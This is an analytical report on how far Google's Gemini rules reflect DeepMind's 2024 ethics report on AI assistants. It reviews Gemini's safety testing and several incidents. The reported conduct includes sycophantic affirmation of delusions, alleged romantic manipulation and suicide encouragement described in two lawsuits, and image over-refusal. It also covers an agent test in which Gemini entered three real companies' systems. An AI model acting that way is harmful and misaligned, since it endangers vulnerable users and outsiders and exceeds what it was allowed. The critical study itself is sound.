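Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* links to the "recent paper on the Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" as an example of how Google shares what it learns with researchers, but it doesn't credit the report with any of Gemini's rules. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, co-wrote the overview and is listed last among the report's 57 authors, so at least one person responsible for explaining Gemini to the public knew the report well.

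Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further in Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*, writing that a large research project on the ethics of advanced assistants "continues to inform our research, development and deployment". SiliconANGLE's *Google outlines plan to build a universal AI assistant* (2025) dates his announcement to 20 May 2025, during Google's annual developer conference. Hassabis is in a position to know, and the word "deployment" means his claim covers products as well as research. But he was promoting new products and didn't name anything Google had done differently because of the project.

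According to TNW's summary of the *Guardian*'s 2026 profile of Gabriel, Google trains its models not to pretend to be people, partly thanks to Gabriel's work. This is the most specific claim and the best direct evidence of influence on Gemini's behaviour, but it is second-hand, and TNW doesn't identify the *Guardian*'s source. The summary also credits Gabriel's work in general rather than the report specifically, and he had been at DeepMind for seven years when the report came out.

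### The rule against pretending to be human

The claim fits what Gabriel has said in public. He told Fry that he and his colleagues had been "very clear" that AI shouldn't pretend to be human. He was content for an assistant to speak natural language, which makes it easier to use, but he didn't want people to forget they were talking to an AI. When Gabriel and Manzini announced the report, they also asked how users could reliably identify AI assistants. But these are recommendations, and Gabriel didn't tell Fry that Gemini follows them.

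In 2022, DeepMind researchers gave the chatbot Sparrow 23 rules, including one against claiming a human identity. They asked people to try to make Sparrow break a particular rule, used the results to train a second model to recognise violations, and then trained Sparrow to avoid them. The rule against claiming a human identity therefore didn't originate in the 2024 report.

Gabriel co-wrote the Sparrow paper, so TNW's claim may well be true of him but not of the report. The report may still have helped keep the rule in place or given Google better reasons for it. Chapter 10, for instance, explains how a friendly voice can affect people who know they are talking to software, an effect that a ban on false claims doesn't address.

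In a passage on Gemini's *persona*, or how it presents itself, Google's overview of the Gemini app warns that the assistant may seem to have opinions or emotions, "like love or sadness", because it learned from human writing. Google says it has guidelines for how Gemini may represent itself and continues to fine-tune the model to give "objective responses". Chapter 10 of the report also attributes some human-like statements to training data. But Google calls the overview a living document, so its last update, on 25 July 2024, doesn't show when the passage was written. A copy saved before April 2024 would show whether the passage predates the report.

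Google's undated *Gemini Apps FAQ* tells users that "Gemini isn't human" and has no thoughts or feelings of its own. It adds that Gemini can't replace family, friends, teachers or doctors, or make important life decisions for anyone. This advice is close to the report's concern about dependence. The FAQ is more definite about AI minds than Bales and Gabriel were in 2026, when they argued that societies will have to deliberate about them.

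### Protections for teenagers, and the laws

Google's protections for minors come closest to the report's wording. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes measures to stop Gemini from acting like a companion to users under 18. Gemini may not claim to be human or to have human attributes. To prevent emotional dependence, it also avoids language that "simulates intimacy or expresses needs". Chapter 11 of the report had advised developers not to have an assistant say that it missed the user, which is an example of expressing a need.

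However, the report's advice was meant for users of all ages, and it gave special attention to lonely adults. Jones Bell, Google's clinical director for consumer and mental health, and Richardson, its vice president for trust and safety, don't mention the report. They call the protections "existing" but don't say when they began. They also say that Google has trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs. This resembles the report's concern with sycophancy, but they present it as part of helping people in acute mental health crises, not as a general rule against flattery.

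Google was already under pressure to protect young users when it published its update in April 2026. In September 2025, Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, had rated both the under-13 and teenage versions of Gemini "High Risk" in *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters*. The organisation thought both versions looked like the adult product with some safety features added. Lawsuits against Google and its rivals were also mounting, as KQED reported in *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*.

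US state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), on the website of Virginia's Division of Legislative Services. California had already passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human, and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

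In 2021, before either Sparrow or the report was published, the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act included a legal duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI. The final Act kept it. Any company that planned to sell an assistant in Europe therefore had a reason to keep it from presenting itself as a person, whatever the company's own views on ethics.

These laws explain some of Google's rules better than others. A company can satisfy a duty to disclose with an on-screen notice, so that duty doesn't explain Google's protection against an assistant telling a lonely 15-year-old that it missed him. The lawsuits and the laws aimed at companion chatbots come closer to explaining it. The 2026 laws explain less because Google's protections already existed by 7 April of that year, though companies often prepare for a law before it passes.

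Legal pressure and the report could also have worked together. For example, a lawyer might tell a product team that it needs a rule about emotional dependence, and the team might then ask the company's ethics researchers what the rule should cover. Google would then have the rule because of the law, but the wording might come from the report. Confirming this would take Google's own records rather than its public posts.

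### Where the resemblance is faint

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list six kinds of output that Gemini should avoid: threats to child safety, help with dangerous activities, gore, harmful factual errors, harassment and incitement, and sexually explicit material. The guidelines don't cover persona, manipulation or dependence. Google evidently has other rules, since the overview mentions persona guidelines, so it may also have rules on manipulation and dependence.

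Chapter 5 of the report sorts an assistant's failures by who gains and who loses. Some of the six categories in Google's guidelines for Gemini fit this scheme well. Wrong medical information harms the user and benefits nobody, and instructions for building a weapon could favour a user over society. But none of the six covers an assistant that favours its developer. If Gemini ranked a hotel first because Google earned more from it, the answer could comply with every guideline.

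Google's broader statements are also mostly about the user. In the overview, Google sums up its approach by saying that Gemini should "follow your directions, adapt to your needs, and safeguard your experience". A separate page about that approach tells users that "Gemini is what you make it". Some statements do cover people who don't use Gemini. Web publishers, for example, can use a control called Google-Extended to keep their sites from being used to improve Gemini. But Google doesn't describe its own commercial interest as something that could conflict with the user's. Alignment among four parties is the report's most distinctive idea, so a clear trace of it would have been good evidence of influence.

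The overview says Google uses reinforcement learning from human feedback to steer Gemini towards "the most widely preferred responses", but chapters 5 and 6 of the report warn against relying on preferences in this way. The report had been out for only three months, too short a time to change how Google trained its models, so this difference is weak evidence about its later influence.

On privacy, Google emphasises user control. Users can review, export and delete their data, and they can stop Google from using future chats to improve its technology. These controls don't ensure contextual integrity, because an assistant could still tell a user's employer about her headaches.

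Gemini Spark's requests for confirmation fit the report's requirement that an assistant act by means its user would expect. But banks and online shops had been asking customers to confirm payments for years, and a company that skipped this step would soon have to pay for orders its users didn't want.

### The manipulation threshold

The *Frontier Safety Framework* is Google DeepMind's procedure for managing severe risks from its most advanced models. It is built around *critical capability levels*, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for *harmful manipulation*, which applies to models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) also described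 this as a new category.

Google DeepMind added the manipulation threshold 17 months after the report. It had issued two versions of the framework without it since the report, which the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates to May 2024 and February 2025. The Gemini 3 Pro report lists manipulation among four areas where severe risk seems most likely, along with cybersecurity, machine-learning research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold "exploratory".

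Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, explains how the thresholds work. Researchers identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum abilities it would need. Before the company releases a new frontier model, they run "early warning evaluations" to see how close it is to each threshold. If the results reach a lower alert level, the company examines the model more closely and prepares a response. If a model crosses the threshold, the company can release it only after judging that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

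This covers much less than chapter 9 of the report. The framework defines misuse as harm caused by "threat actors", such as a hostile group that uses Gemini to mislead voters, so the definition excludes a developer whose assistant lies to the developer's own customers. Such lies may also never cause severe harm. Version 3.1 added a lower tier of thresholds for significant risks that fall short of severe, but only for CBRN threats, machine-learning research and misalignment, and not yet for manipulation.

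The framework also lets Google DeepMind consider what competitors have released. If another public model is just as capable and has few safeguards, releasing Gemini may add little risk. This reasoning makes sense for a pathogen recipe, since a criminal could get it elsewhere. On the report's view, it applies less well to manipulation, because a person deceived by Gemini is wronged just as much even if a rival's chatbot would have deceived her too.

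The tests behind the threshold are closer to the report than the threshold is, and they are the clearest link between the people who wrote the report and what Google does with Gemini. El-Sayed, who co-wrote chapter 9, and Akbulut, who co-wrote chapter 10, developed the distinction between process harm and outcome harm. Akbulut then led the manipulation study of Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind says these evaluations are the foundation for how it tests its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, for harmful manipulation.

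Google might have tested for manipulation even without the report. Google DeepMind researchers had already tested Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion and deception by March 2024. Other developers now test for manipulation too. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no part in the report, but its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists "Harmful Manipulation" alongside cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. xAI may have copied the category from Google, since the card came out seven months after Google's threshold. The category alone is therefore weak evidence of the report's influence, and the case for that influence depends on who designed Google's tests and what they chose to measure.

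### The links compared

In the table, a "strong" link would meet all three conditions for influence. None of them does.

| Concept in the report | Google's rule or wording | Date | Strength of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant shouldn't pretend to be human | Gemini "isn't human"; for minors, it may not claim to be | FAQ undated; protections for minors described April 2026 | Moderate for Gabriel's work, weak for the report, because Sparrow had the rule in 2022 |
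| Avoiding emotional dependence | For minors, no language that "simulates intimacy or expresses needs" | Described April 2026, start unknown | Weak: a close match, but lawsuits and laws also explain it |
| Manipulation | A threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour | September 2025 | Moderate for the tests, weak for the threshold |
| Acting as the user expects | Spark asks before it sends, buys or submits | 2026 | Weak: a common precaution |
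| Alignment among four parties | "Follow your directions, adapt to your needs, and safeguard your experience" | July 2024 or earlier | None visible |
| Limits of preferences | Training towards "the most widely preferred responses" | July 2024 or earlier | None visible; the report criticises this approach |
| Privacy as contextual integrity | Controls for reviewing, exporting and deleting data | July 2024 or earlier | None visible |

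The links are stronger in areas where the researchers who wrote the report later did experiments or had already worked on a chatbot. Ideas that would require Google to change how it makes money or trains its models barely appear in these texts. One would expect this pattern if the researchers influenced the tests they ran themselves and had less say over the product, but seven rows are too few to establish that this is what happened.

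### Gemini's tests by layer

Google has published tests or measurements of Gemini in each of chapter 19's three layers.

| Test or measurement | What it can show | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff "red teams" try to make the app break its guidelines | Whether Gemini produces forbidden content | Capability |
| Experts judge answers to 50 hostile questions about CBRN threats | Whether the answers are accurate | Capability |
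| Early warning evaluations for cyberattacks and CBRN threats | How close a model is to a dangerous ability | Mainly capability |
| Manipulation study with 10,101 people | Whether Gemini changes what people think and do | Human interaction |
| Energy used by the median text prompt | Part of the app's environmental cost | Systemic impact |

The early warning evaluations can involve people, as the manipulation study does. The red teams consist of people, but they belong in the capability layer because they test Gemini's output rather than its effects on users. The only entry for systemic impact is the energy measurement, which has little to do with the jobs, inequality or misinformation that the report also discusses. Weidinger and colleagues published the three layers six months before the report, so even if Google's tests fit them perfectly, that would suggest the influence of their earlier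 work.

Google DeepMind publishes most of its safety information about a new model in a *model card*, a short document on how the company designed and evaluated the model. The cards cover known limitations, safeguards and safety performance, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). They describe the model, but a user's attachment also depends on the app's voices, memory and reminders. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists limitations including invented facts, attempts to get around its safeguards, slow responses and out-of-date knowledge, and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more.

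A new Gemini model may come out before a long study of the previous one is finished. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list, which runs up to Gemini 4 Argon, dates the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 21 July 2026, 3.7 Flash to 13 August and 3.8 Flash to 2 September. These cards appeared 23 and 20 days apart, so a four-week trial like Kirk and colleagues' that started when either of the first two came out would have ended after the next one appeared.

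Test results for one version of Gemini can apply to the next if both treat people in much the same way, but someone has to check that they do. The *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a new assessment of a later version only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and only if the change could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. An update that made Gemini warmer and more flattering could make users more dependent without improving its performance, and this procedure would give Google DeepMind no reason to test for that.

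## How Gemini has behaved with users and as an agent

Google has admitted that Gemini produced offensive pictures in February 2024 and that a reply it gave a student in November 2024 broke the company's policies. The most serious claims about Gemini's conduct since then come from lawsuits, which give only the plaintiffs' account.

### Pictures of people

In early February 2024, Google let users of the Gemini app create pictures of people. Within three weeks it had turned the feature off because some of the pictures were offensive or historically wrong. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The feature ran on a model called Imagen 2, and Google had tuned it to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. That suits a request for "football players", but the tuning made no exception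 for requests that called for particular people, such as those about a historical period. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Under chapter 5's formula, an aligned assistant benefits its user in ways the user would expect. For these requests, the image feature neither benefited users nor behaved as they would expect, and nobody else gained. A test that used only general requests would have missed the fault. Testers could have paired "a football team" with "a Norwegian football team in 1905" and checked that the second request produced different pictures from the first.

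Michigan Public (2024) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff the responses were "completely unacceptable". He promised new product guidelines, better launch processes, and stronger testing. The report on assistants came out two months later, so its publication can't have prompted these promises. Raghavan said Google would test the feature extensively before restoring it, but he couldn't promise that Gemini would never embarrass anyone again.

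### A reply to a student

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults when it told him that he was a burden on society and asked him to die. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Google called the reply "non-sensical" and said it had violated the company's policies. Google also said it had acted to prevent similar replies, but gave no details in its statement.

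Reddy and his sister thought "non-sensical" understated the danger. She was beside him when he read the message, but someone alone and considering self-harm might have acted on it. Some people on internet forums suspected that a user had manipulated Gemini into writing the message, but Reddy said he had done nothing to provoke it.

In the report's terms, this reply harmed the user and benefited nobody. One reply doesn't show how common the problem was, and ordinary testing could easily miss others like it. If one reply in 100 million were this bad, a test of a million replies would have about a 1% chance of catching one, but an app that gave 500 million replies a day would produce about five a day.

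### Testers posing as teenagers

Testers for Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* (2025) held long conversations with the version of Gemini that Google offered to users aged 13 to 17. The conversations covered 13 subjects, including depression, eating disorders, psychosis and suicide. Gemini could give helpful advice when a tester described an obvious problem in a short message, but it did much worse when the symptoms emerged over a longer conversation.

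One tester wrote that other people could hear her thoughts. Gemini explained that this could be a delusion and urged her to see a professional. When she replied that nothing was wrong with her, it apologised and dropped the subject. In another conversation, Gemini responded appropriately to a user who hadn't slept for days, until she said she was on top of the world and would ace her exam. It then praised her energy and offered to help her study. In a third, the user claimed to receive messages about the future that no one else received. Gemini called this "truly remarkable" and later suggested ways to keep it secret.

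These replies are sycophantic, and the last one could also keep a user from the people most likely to help her. Common Sense Media also criticises Gemini for encouraging a user with signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to take a gap year, but this example is less convincing because a gap year can be a sensible plan. The examples show that Gemini could fail in these ways, but not how often it did. The organisation advises teenagers not to use any chatbot for emotional support, so Gemini's "High" risk rating doesn't mean that it was worse than its rivals.

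Gemini told the testers that it was a computer, and it refused romantic role-play even when they pressed it. It therefore kept to the rule against pretending to be human, even though it encouraged apparent delusions. This result indicates that at least some of the protections for minors that Google called "existing" in April 2026 were working by early September 2025, a month before California passed its law on companion chatbots. Families had already begun to sue over chatbots by then. In 2024, a Florida mother sued Google and another company, Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son's suicide.

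Common Sense Media (2026) assessed Gemini for schools in January and again gave it a "High Risk" rating for keeping children safe.

Cheng and colleagues found flattery in models from Google and its rivals, but neither their study nor AnthroBench measured how well a model responds to someone in crisis.

### The Gavalas lawsuit

On 4 March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, over the death of his son Jonathan, who killed himself in October 2025, aged 36. HNGN's *Florida Father Sues Google* (2026) summarises the allegations in the complaint.

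Jonathan Gavalas was going through a divorce when he began using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, travel plans and writing. When he asked about paying for Google's AI Ultra subscription to get "true AI companionship", the chatbot allegedly encouraged him. After he switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro on 15 August, it began to address him as a romantic partner. When he asked whether they were role-playing, it treated his doubt as a psychiatric symptom.

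According to the complaint, Gemini had told him by late September that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. It then sent him to a site near Miami International Airport to stage a "catastrophic accident", O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. He drove there with knives, but the truck he expected never came. The complaint also includes excerpts from his last conversations, described by CBS News, in which Gemini allegedly presented his death as a way for the two of them to be together.

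Five weeks later, Google said in its April update on mental health that it trains Gemini to direct people to real help and not to reinforce false beliefs. If the allegations are true, Gemini had reinforced false beliefs for weeks instead of directing the user to real help.

They also involve several of the report's concepts. A chatbot can't support a claim to love its user. Calling his doubts an illness is manipulation because it undermines his ability to reason about what he is talking to. Encouraging a lonely man to buy a more expensive subscription for companionship would favour the developer over the user.

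The protections against simulated intimacy that Google described in April 2026 would not have covered Gavalas, because he was an adult. But chapter 11's advice against encouraging emotional dependence would have applied to him.

The complaint also alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times for sensitive content such as self-harm or violence, but that the company didn't restrict the account and no person read the conversations. Google can't have staff read every flagged chat, and many flags are probably false alarms, but it could have them review an account with 38 flags in about two months before most others.

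The plaintiff's lawyers chose the excerpts in the complaint. The full record would show how often Gemini told Gavalas that it was an AI or advised him to get help. It could also show who introduced the fiction and whether Gemini tried to end it. Even the full record may not settle how much the chatbot contributed to his death, since he was also going through a divorce.

### A chatbot in the search engine

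A second lawsuit concerns AI Mode, the part of Google Search where users can converse with Gemini. *Emma v. Google* (2026), a summary of the suit by the plaintiffs' lawyers at EdTech Law Center dated 4 November, alleges that Gemini told a 13-year-old girl she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. She had begun using AI Mode on a school laptop in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month by March. The lawyers also allege that neither her parents nor the school received an alert.

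The lawyers say Emma never sought out the chatbot, which appeared in her search engine one day. Chapter 5's formula requires an assistant to act at its user's request. It is harder to say what a user has requested when a search box becomes a companion, particularly if she is 13. The suit includes a claim under California's law on companion chatbots, so a court may have to decide whether the law covers a chatbot inside a search engine.

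Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had tested the same feature that summer. Its researchers made more than 2,500 searches on accounts set up for minors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google's AI search puts kids at risk* (2026). Google Search's AI features missed signs of suicide risk, described a symptom of an eating disorder as normal and gave instructions for making sexually explicit fakes. Common Sense Media (2026) gave the features its lowest rating, "Unacceptable Risk".

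Google replied that the researchers had tried a narrow set of queries that didn't reflect how people search. That is a fair objection to using the results to estimate how often ordinary searches go wrong. But a child at risk may well type something unusual, so a safety test has to include unusual queries. The institute gets some of its funding from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with Google, though it says it alone controls its findings. An independent team could check the findings by repeating the searches.

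### Three companies' systems

In May 2026, a Gemini model acting as an agent reached the open internet during a test and entered systems that belonged to three real companies. The test, run by the security company Irregular, involved retrieving information from a fictional company. Irregular had used fictional names that overlapped with those of real organisations, according to Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out*.

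Google confirmed the incidents in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers*. Heather Adkins, who leads Google's security engineering, said the model had stopped on its own in all three cases. She also said the three companies knew about the incidents and that Google and Irregular had changed how they run such tests. Google did not consider the behaviour misalignment. It said it did not need to disclose the incidents because Gemini's safety mechanisms had stopped the model, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*.

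Suppose a locksmith agrees to test the locks at number 12 but opens number 21 by mistake, then leaves when he sees a stranger's photographs. He meant no harm, and stopping counts in his favour. But he should have checked the address, and he has wronged the family even if nothing is missing. Google seems to use "misalignment" to mean that a model pursues the wrong aims, and on that definition its verdict may be right. The report's broader definition includes harm to outsiders that benefits nobody, so under it the verdict would depend on whether the three companies were harmed.

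Gemini compares well in one respect with Anthropic's Claude, which reportedly carried on in a similar test after recognising that it had reached real companies' systems. But much of this comparison relies on the developers' own accounts.

Google's reason for staying silent is weaker than its defence of the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about the problem in late July, and that Google was the last to make it public. Other developers and testing companies could have learned from the incident whether or not the model stopped. A year earlier, Gabriel, Keeling and Manzini had proposed in *Nature* a shared system for reporting incidents with agents. Under such a system, a company couldn't withhold a report just because its safeguards eventually worked.

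### Why the conduct departs from the rules

Some of the failures look like training that didn't carry over to new situations. The image generator applied a sensible preference for variety to requests it didn't fit. Gemini's version for teenagers recognised a delusion when a tester described a textbook symptom, but not when another tester presented hers as an exciting invention. Enthusiasm is usually a good response to a teenager's invention, so a model that has learned to encourage people needs to recognise the exceptions. Better training could fix these failures without changing Google's rules.

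Long conversations make such failures more likely. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a user who receives ten replies has a 1% chance of getting a harmful one, and a user who receives 3,000 has a 95% chance. This assumes that replies are independent, which may be too optimistic. A language model continues the text it has been given, so a fiction that has lasted for weeks may well continue, just as human-like replies in AnthroBench tended to lead to more human-like replies. A developer could limit the length of conversations or restart some of them, but users would lose the continuity that makes an assistant useful.

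Other causes are product decisions, which better training can't reverse. Google described its protections against simulated intimacy as measures for minors, and it gave a 13-year-old the same version of the app as a 17-year-old. Parents could turn off the AI features in Search only by turning off Search entirely. If the Gavalas complaint is right about the 38 flags, Google's software also detected danger and no one at the company acted on it.

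Both lawsuits attribute such decisions to commercial pressure. The Gavalas complaint claims that Google designed Gemini to "maximize engagement through emotional dependency" in order to dominate the market (Jones, 2026, *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide*). Emma's lawyers allege that Google's executives knew the Gemini model released in December 2025 was their most dangerous yet and rushed it out to gain on competitors.

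Much of Google's future now depends on Google DeepMind, and Demis Hassabis has called the race between AI companies "wartime", according to TNW. This pressure gives executives a motive, but it doesn't prove that they knowingly gave up safety for growth. Internal test results and messages from before the December release would be much better evidence, and the lawsuit may force Google to produce them.

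Commercial pressure also explains some cases better than others. It could explain a hurried launch of the image generator, and Pichai's promise to improve launch processes suggests that the old ones were inadequate. It doesn't explain why the generator refused harmless requests, which would have driven users away, or why the chatbot threatened a student, which benefited no one. OpenAI has faced several similar wrongful-death claims, so training methods or incentives that the companies share are probably at least part of the explanation.

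### The knife comparison

Helen King, who sets Google DeepMind's strategy for responsible AI, has compared the developer to a knife maker. In TNW's account of her view, the maker can't control how people use a knife but can cover the blade and warn them.

This is a reasonable defence when someone deliberately misuses Gemini, for example to make sexual images of a classmate. A developer can make this harder but can't prevent every attempt. The comparison fits Reddy's case much less well, because he wanted help with his homework. He told CBS News that a person who threatened someone might face repercussions, and that companies should be accountable too.

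Google's other critics blame the product's design. Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, objects to adapting an adult chatbot for children instead of building one around their needs. The two lawsuits treat Gemini's behaviour as a fault in the product. A developer has far more control over its product than a knife maker, because it can monitor conversations for signs of danger and change a model after millions of people have started using it.

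King's comparison implies that a developer has a duty to make its product safe and a duty to warn people of its dangers. Emma's lawyers accuse Google of defective design and failure to warn, which correspond closely to leaving the blade uncovered and not telling people that it is sharp. Google and its critics could therefore agree that a developer has both duties and still disagree about whether Google has fulfilled them.

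### What prompted Google's changes

Most of the changes that users can see came after complaints, press reports or lawsuits.

| Google's change | Date | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Paused pictures of people and promised better testing | February 2024 | Public complaints about the pictures |
| Took unspecified action against threatening replies | November 2024 | Reddy's complaint |
| Added a threshold for harmful manipulation | September 2025 | Google DeepMind's research on manipulation |
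| Made crisis helplines easier to reach and described training against false beliefs | April 2026 | Common Sense Media's tests (seven months earlier) and the Gavalas lawsuit (five weeks earlier) |
| Changed its security tests with Irregular | By September 2026 | Irregular's warning in July |
| Confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems | September 2026 | The *Wall Street Journal*'s report |
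| Began building alerts for parents | Reported November 2026 | Outside tests and lawsuits, though the start date is unknown |

The April 2026 changes are the hardest to attribute. When a conversation suggests self-harm, Gemini now shows a one-touch link to a crisis helpline and keeps it visible until the conversation ends, according to Kumari's *Google updates Gemini with mental health support features and safety tools*. Google also promised $30 million over three years to help crisis helplines expand. techAU's *Google updates Gemini with new mental health tools* says clinical and engineering teams have been training Gemini to gently distinguish a user's experience from objective fact.

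That training addresses the Gavalas allegations just as well as it addresses the conversation in which Gemini backed down about a delusion. Google could have added a helpline link in the five weeks after the lawsuit, but the training and funding probably took longer to arrange, so the lawsuit may have influenced the timing of the announcement more than the work itself.

The alerts for parents are also unlikely to be a response to Emma's lawsuit alone. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck, 2026) reported signs of the unreleased feature two days after the date of the suit, which left little time to build it in response. An alert could save a child's life, and chapter 13 similarly calls for an assistant to tell the emergency services when its user collapses. But some children will stop confiding in Gemini if they know it may tell their parents, and a few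 have good reason to fear their parents. Google could let a child name another trusted adult, such as a school counsellor, to receive the alert.

Research has had a clearer effect on how Google tests its models than on what users see. The manipulation threshold came six months before the Gavalas lawsuit, and Google DeepMind researchers developed the experiments behind it. But those experiments measured whether people changed their minds in a single session, so they wouldn't detect an attachment that grows over seven weeks.

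Testers could find out whether the April training worked by repeating the 2025 conversations with the current Gemini app. The Youth AI Safety Institute's summer tests came after the training and had poor results, but they covered Google Search, so they don't show whether the training worked in the app.
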